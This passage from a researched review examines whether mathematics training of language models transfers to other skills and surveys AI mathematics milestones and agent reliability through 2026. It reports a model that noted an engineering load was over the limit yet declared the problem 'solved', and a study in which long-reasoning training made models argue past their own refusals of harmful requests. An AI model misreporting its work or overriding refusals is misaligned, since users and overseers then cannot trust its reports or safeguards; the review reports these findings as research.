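| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Common sense about time | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Using software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Questions about a passage | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Following instructions | −6.6 | −1.2 |

This experiment partly contradicts the one by Huan and colleagues, which used the same base model and almost the same problems. Their reinforcement learning slightly improved the model's scores on following instructions and spotting invented facts, but in this experiment both scores fell by more than 6 points.

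Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the way training changes a model's choice of strategy. Suppose a model starts 50% of problems by using algebra, 30% by trying out values and 20% by recalling a similar case. If only algebra and trying out values work on the training problems, reinforcement learning drives recall towards zero and keeps the other two in proportion, so they rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. On a new task where only trying out values works, the model now starts the right way 37.5% of the time instead of 30%. On a task where only recalling a similar case works, such as recognising a disease from its symptoms, its chance of starting the right way falls from 20% to almost zero.

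Supervised fine-tuning is riskier on this account, because the model keeps only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used algebra, the model would also stop trying out values, even though that solved the training problems. The researchers prove both results for a simplified model of training.

They looked for this change in practice by classifying the methods in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, with 16 solutions to each question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model used three methods before training and only one in all 16 solutions afterward. However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that didn't appear in any of the 16 earlier solutions to the same question. Some of those methods may be new, or the untrained model may use them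 too rarely for them to show up in 16 tries.

The untrained model could already solve most of the problems on which it improved. With one try at each AIME 2024 problem, it succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 33.5% after training. With 1,024 tries, it solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 83.3% after training. Training made the model more likely to solve these problems in one try but didn't increase the number it could solve. On BoxNet, a type of puzzle the untrained model rarely solved, training increased the share it could solve in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

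The strategy account is plausible, but it could fit either a gain or a loss on a test of common sense, because nobody knows in advance which strategies help on such a test. The researchers also classified only Qwen's solutions, not Gemma's. A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that Gemma's earlier training had left less room for improvement. Gemma gained at most 4.4 points on any mathematics test, so it had little improvement that could transfer to other kinds of tests.

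### Training on a number game

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported better results from supervised fine-tuning in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained the same Qwen3-14B base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the problems, they got much the same result as Huan and colleagues, with better mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. After eight passes, many of the scores that had fallen rose above their starting level.

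Repetition mattered more than variety. With the number and size of training updates held constant, eight passes through 2,500 problems led to a score of 59.9% on graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 problems. The supervised training in the two earlier experiments lasted only 1.5 passes, so both may have stopped near the low point.

Ren and colleagues also trained a copy on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, one solution is 7 × 3 + 25. Countdown needs only elementary arithmetic, but a player usually has to try several combinations, abandon those that fail and check the result. Qwen3-32B wrote the training solutions, which included all of these attempts. For comparison, the researchers trained a third copy on the ordinary mathematics problems with only a tidy solution to each,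 without the long reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics, long reasoning | Mathematics, tidy solutions | Countdown, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 91.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| Programming | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
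| Following instructions | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |

Training on the game improved the model's programming and science more than training on varied mathematics problems with tidy solutions did. The game taught no science, so the model most likely improved because it learned to try something, check it and go back if it failed. Learning to finish with a clear answer probably isn't the main reason, since the tidy solutions also taught that and helped less.

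Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that training on elementary arithmetic can improve reasoning elsewhere, but the arithmetic may have mattered little. The model imitated thousands of long solutions by a larger model and might have learned the same habits from solutions to crosswords. Ordinary word problems with short solutions lack the trial and error that seems to have made Countdown useful.

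Training a model on puzzles can also improve its mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on constraint puzzles. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 16% to 36%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or backtrack. An extra reward for unusual correct solutions restored those behaviors and produced part of the gain.

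Habits from long reasoning don't help everywhere. The Countdown model became slightly worse at following instructions, and Ren and colleagues found that mathematics training with long reasoning made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The models' reasoning often justified answering, for example on the grounds that the request was educational. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after this training, compared with 31.0% after training on tidy solutions and 6.3% before either kind of training. The researchers suggest that a model trained to persist through obstacles may treat its own refusal as an obstacle to overcome.

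The benefits also depended on the model. After training on the same mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version wrote longer answers but gained little or got worse on every test. Training on Countdown hardly improved the mathematics of InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than Qwen3-14B but weaker at reasoning.

### Shared methods and shared subjects

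If a model can carry a way of working from one problem to another, training on a problem should help more with problems that share its method than with those that share only its subject. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this within mathematics in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, using 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), half solved by one method and half by another.

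One of the methods was double counting. Suppose ten people each shake hands with three others. Counting by person gives 10 × 3 = 30, but this counts every handshake twice, so there were 15. Probability problems can use the same method. To see whether sharing a method or a subject mattered more, the researchers tested models on, for example, probability problems solved by double counting. Some models had trained on combinatorics problems that used the same method, and others on probability problems that used a different one.

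Training on problems that shared the test problems' method gave higher scores than training on problems that shared their topic in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 points across five models. In a second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two other methods, the advantage was 14.3 points. Similar wording can't explain this, because the same-topic problems resembled the test problems more closely. In the first experiment, training on the same topic with a different method lowered Qwen3-4B's average score by 6.3 points compared with no training.

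An AI system wrote these problems, and the researchers kept only those for which three other AI systems agreed on the method, so the methods were probably easier to tell apart than in a textbook. The experiment also tested transfer only from one kind of mathematics to another, so it is weak evidence about transfer to law or medicine. Still, the result fits the experiments in which students could apply an algebra method to physics because the calculation was the same.

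Training a model on one kind of problem doesn't necessarily improve it on another kind that goes by the same label. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) studied questions about time, which researchers usually divide into arithmetic (such as converting between time zones) and understanding (such as working out which event came first). They used reinforcement learning to train six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on one kind of question from one dataset, then tested them on both kinds from two datasets.

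Scores on the kind of question used in training rose by an average of 7 to 23 points. On the same kind of question from the other dataset, the change was between −3.2 and +1.1 points. Training on one set of time calculations therefore gave almost no help with another, even though the two sets are much more alike than arithmetic and general reasoning are.

The only large transfer was within a single dataset, where training on arithmetic questions raised scores on understanding questions by 11.1 points. Abbood and colleagues read the answers and found that the gain came largely from formatting. Both kinds of question required a letter as the answer, and models that had learned to give a letter on arithmetic questions also gave one on understanding questions.

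They then trained the models on 428 questions from other subjects that demanded a lot of quantitative or logical reasoning. The models improved at both kinds of reasoning, by the study's own measure, but their accuracy on questions about time didn't change. The researchers conclude that these questions depend more on knowledge, such as how long things usually take, than on calculation. If a lack of knowledge limits a model's performance on a task, better reasoning won't raise its score much.

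### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can also rise substantially after mathematics training that gives it almost no information about mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning but assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether its answers were correct. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

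*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much a fragment's probability can change in one round, often to about 20% in either direction. Without this limit, random rewards should cancel out, since they push the model equally in every direction. A fragment with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20% more likely, because its probability would exceed 1, so the limit never blocks an increase for it but does block large decreases. As a result, the model does more of what it already tended to do.

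Qwen2.5-Math already tended to write computer code as part of its reasoning, and its accuracy rose as it did so more often. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from about 65% to more than 90%. Random rewards may therefore have strengthened a useful habit without teaching the model anything new.

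Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two alternatives. The first is contamination. Qwen had probably seen many of the MATH-500 questions, and in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) only correct rewards gave stable gains on fresh problems. The second is that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. According to the review, the question is still open, but the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

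Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, for comparing trained models with poorly prompted base models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the standard chat format made the Qwen base models do much worse. Lyu recounts that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math just for putting something in a box raised its MATH-500 score by 13.8 points.

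*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to find out how much ability a model has but doesn't normally use. Random rewards could also improve experiments on transfer. If mathematics training raises a model's science score, researchers could train another copy on the same problems with random rewards. If that copy's science score rose just as much, learning to solve the problems correctly would not be the cause.

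### Elementary problems and frontier systems

Most of these experiments used problems far above elementary level. Huan and colleagues trained models on problems ranging from fairly easy to the upper levels of high-school competitions, and measured progress in mathematics only with competition tests. Lyu cites a study in which Du and colleagues trained models on the elementary problems in GSM8K. Most of what carried over to the harder problems in MATH-500 was answer format. If elementary practice mostly teaches format even for harder mathematics, it is unlikely to improve reasoning in other subjects much.

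The models were also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models may benefit more, since Ren and colleagues found that transfer increased with capability, and the format effect nearly disappeared in Lyu's 32-billion-parameter pair. But a frontier model has already had extensive training in reasoning so, like Gemma, it may have less unused ability for mathematics problems to bring out.

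Frontier developers also train models on many subjects at once, and the mixture changes the result. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics problems they used to train Qwen, its score on a programming test rose from 23.6% to 30.2% and its ACPBench score from 66.1% to 72.1%, but its instruction-following score fell from 59.6% to 56.7%. In a commercial system, extra instruction-following data could easily reverse that drop.

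Experiments on small open models can therefore show that a particular kind of transfer is possible and which measurement errors can be mistaken for it, but they can't show how much of a frontier model's skill at law or medicine comes from its mathematics training. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same system twice, once with the mathematics problems and once with other material in their place.

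## What AI systems went on to do after mastering elementary mathematics

When models were still failing word problems, several researchers predicted what such systems would later be able to do. We can now check many of those predictions against what frontier systems have done.

### From word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

By 2024 the leading models scored close to the maximum on GSM8K. That November, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, which contains hundreds of unpublished problems written by experts, and the best model solved about 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao said of the hardest problems, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least". *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* recounts that little more than a month after FrontierMath was introduced, OpenAI reported a score of 25% for its o3 model.

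In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Contestants have to write full proofs, so a right answer reached by faulty steps earns little.

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the next test was unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing around 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some only because someone noticed an old proof. AI systems can go through such lists quickly. Tao says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that they are very good at finding "low-hanging fruit", but he warns of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported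 failures".

In a project called First Proof, which counted failures as well as successes, mathematicians set ten research problems and paid experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the problems and the best system solved six or seven. The totals are uncertain because it was unclear whether the flaws in some proofs would be easy to repair.

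Much bigger results followed within months. OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in August and to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 more problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI included a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, for 42% of the results. Among the rest, three proofs or their companions had to be withdrawn within days and 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

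One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on one line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver near 1. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one calls its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

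The two results differ in how precisely they let us estimate the number of primes. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10<sup>16</sup>. Leaving out smaller factors, the October result limits the error of the standard estimate to about (10<sup>16</sup>)<sup>7/8</sup> = 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about (10<sup>16</sup>)<sup>1/2</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million.

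The proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis came on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found it by working with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

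### Coins, water and Lake Michigan

Only three years earlier, elementary problems were still too hard for AI systems. In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, Davis (2024) judged that no AI could reliably solve word problems combining simple mathematics with common sense in either May or December 2023.

In one of his examples, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet exactly 31 cents, then she gives him half her pennies. George starts with 92 cents and can only make 31 with a quarter and six pennies, which leaves him 61. Harriet now has ten pennies, so she gives him five, and he has 66 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to work out which coins change hands.

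Another example is to find the depth of the water in a cylinder 8 cm across after someone pours in 200 cubic centimetres of water and adds a stone cube 4 cm on a side. Together the water and stone take up 264 cubic centimetres, and the cylinder's base has an area of about 50.3 square centimetres, so the depth is 264 ÷ 50.3, or about 5.25 cm. This calculation works only because the depth is more than 4 cm, so the water covers the stone.

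Davis recorded AI systems failing problems that people find easy while solving some that people find hard. GPT-4, with access to the calculating program WolframAlpha, correctly found the probability that a random point in a 100-dimensional box lies close to its boundary. But it answered that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan could not live 100 miles apart, although anyone who knows how long the lake is can easily see that they could. A chatbot based on GPT-4 gave a total of 11 marbles instead of 12, even though it listed each child's marbles correctly.

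Current systems are far better at problems like these. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on easy mathematical and algorithmic prompts. The remaining failures tend to involve what Davis called knowledge of the world more than arithmetic. In early 2026, for example, chatbots were still advising a man who wanted to wash his car to walk to the car wash.

### Which predictions held up

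Despite these weaknesses, Davis wrote that it was "not a safe assumption" that a technology unable to count to six would have little effect on research in advanced mathematics. He pointed out that chess programs play very well without being able to name a fork or discuss an article in a chess journal. He doubted that common sense would matter much for constructing formal proofs, and the Lean proofs of 2026 support that view.

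Davis expected common sense to matter more in applications such as biology and medicine, where someone has to judge which parts of a mathematical model correspond to reality. Yang and Wang's engineering tests fit that expectation, since Claude Opus 5 noted that a load was over the limit and still reported the problem "solved". Davis also guessed, with much less confidence, that the same limitations would make it hard for AI to read mathematics written by people. That guess looks less accurate now, since Howlett reports that models are particularly good at finding obscure results in the literature and trying known techniques on new problems.

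Predictions of a fixed limit were much less accurate. Mirzadeh and colleagues took one small model's failure to improve at longer word problems as a sign that more training data wouldn't make language models reason better. Later models overcame most of the weakness on altered problems and went on to prove new theorems, so that weakness did not mark a ceiling for language models in general. The narrower claim, that the models of 2024 often reasoned badly, can still be true, because later models' success doesn't make Gemma2-27b-it any better at ignoring the irrelevant detail that some of Oliver's kiwis were small.

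The newer systems aren't plain language models, so the ceiling could still hold for plain ones. Howlett explains that a product such as ChatGPT-5.5 Pro combines several models, some of which check the others' work and prompt them to continue. The best system in First Proof used the same ChatGPT model but could also consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini, and it solved about two more problems. These additions help, but the council's members were language models too, and a limit that disappears when several of them check each other's work does little to help predict what AI systems can do.

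### Many attempts and a "nose" for the right one

AI "seems to do a lot better at certain types of maths than others", Bloom told Physics World. A few days after OpenAI announced its ten solutions, the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to work out which types. He observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that in almost all of their most famous solutions, models had settled the question by finding a single example or counterexample.

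Gowers doubted that models have a special talent for proving that things exist, because mathematicians can restate many theorems in that form. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means that there exists a number beyond which every odd number is such a sum, but nobody would say that Vinogradov had found an example of a number. Mathematicians also look for examples in several ways. They may try standard objects one after another, pick an object at random, or make a guess, work out why it fails and improve it. Gowers thought that models might be good at the first two and worse at the third, which requires a sense of whether an approach is making progress.

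His explanation was that models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can make many failed attempts. Human mathematicians can't make as many, so they rely on what he called a "nose" for which paths to abandon. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten plausible continuations. A 12-step proof then has 10<sup>12</sup> possible paths, which a fast computer might be able to search, but a 40-step proof has 10<sup>40</sup>, too many for any computer. Someone who can rule out eight of the ten continuations at every step of the longer proof has only 2<sup>40</sup> paths left, about a trillion.

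Gowers had partly anecdotal evidence that models lacked this sense. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress. He also pointed out that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models can't easily learn from them which directions to avoid.

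*On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) notes that in May he had judged ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to have produced the equivalent of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" in under two hours. He thought the models would probably acquire a nose "quite soon", and suggested that one could recognise it by a proof whose method is new and surprising but seems natural with hindsight.

The October release showed that models could do more than find counterexamples, which made up only 78 of its 372 results (21%) by Leech and colleagues' count. The release is less of a problem for Gowers's explanation, which is about how models search. For instance, the model's stated contribution to the paper on the zeros beyond 7/8 was to make two existing methods compatible. Familiar methods can still lead to very surprising results. The number theorist Frank Calegari described this one as a result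 that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

It is too early to say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes Gowers's test. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no human-readable paper because the written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. He may therefore have made some of the decisions about which paths to abandon.

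### Uneven abilities in 2026

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call models "jagged" because they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail others that most people find simple. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how much the company's coding agents speed up its own research, found large differences in performance even within AI research. In October, the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

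These figures are changing quickly, so weaknesses measured one autumn may be gone by the next. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Models also differ in how often they decline to answer a question instead of answering it wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 59% of the time. In October the company had reported a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and 16 declined questions, while a rate of 4% means only one or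 two wrong answers. Declining when appropriate is a separate skill from solving problems, and GPT-6.2 Astra is much better at solving problems.

Artificial Analysis found in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that the same model was the best at controlling a simulated humanoid robot, but it succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. For a general-purpose language model, controlling a robot at all is a large advance over solving word problems, but that failure rate would be too high for most jobs.

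Agents are also unreliable at office work. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks that agents carry out from short requests, using realistic collections of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Even agents based on the leading models failed to fully complete four in ten tasks on average. Full completion is a strict standard, because an agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time would complete only about 60% of tasks with ten requirements.

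An agent that has completed a task once may fail it the next time. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds a substantial gap, for all models, between how often agents succeed at least once in several tries and how often they succeed every time. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each of five independent tries has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

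### Many changes at once

Developers have changed many things about AI models since 2021, so it is hard to tell whether learning arithmetic led to harder mathematics and then to other skills. They built larger models and trained them on more data, used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length, and trained them in programming and other fields as well as mathematics. They also gave them tools for running code and checking proofs. Any of these changes could have improved both mathematics and other skills, and no one can observe how the same models would have developed without training in mathematics.

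Even a single change can affect a score. In First Proof, the council raised ChatGPT's score although the model had received no further training in mathematics. Someone who compared only the two scores might have attributed the difference to greater mathematical ability.

AI systems may also have advanced unusually far in mathematics because computers can check proofs. Lean can check each proof a model attempts in training, and a mathematician can trust a proof that passes without understanding it. Nothing comparable can check whether an agent has picked the right receipts for an expense claim, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in office work.

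Systems that can prove major theorems still have trouble with emails and spreadsheets, which is evidence against the strongest version of the chain, in which mathematical reasoning was all that held models back elsewhere. Those tasks must also depend on something else, such as keeping track of a messy set of files or noticing what a short request leaves out. Mathematical training might still have helped with the parts that require careful reasoning, but the historical record doesn't show how much it contributed apart from everything else developers changed.
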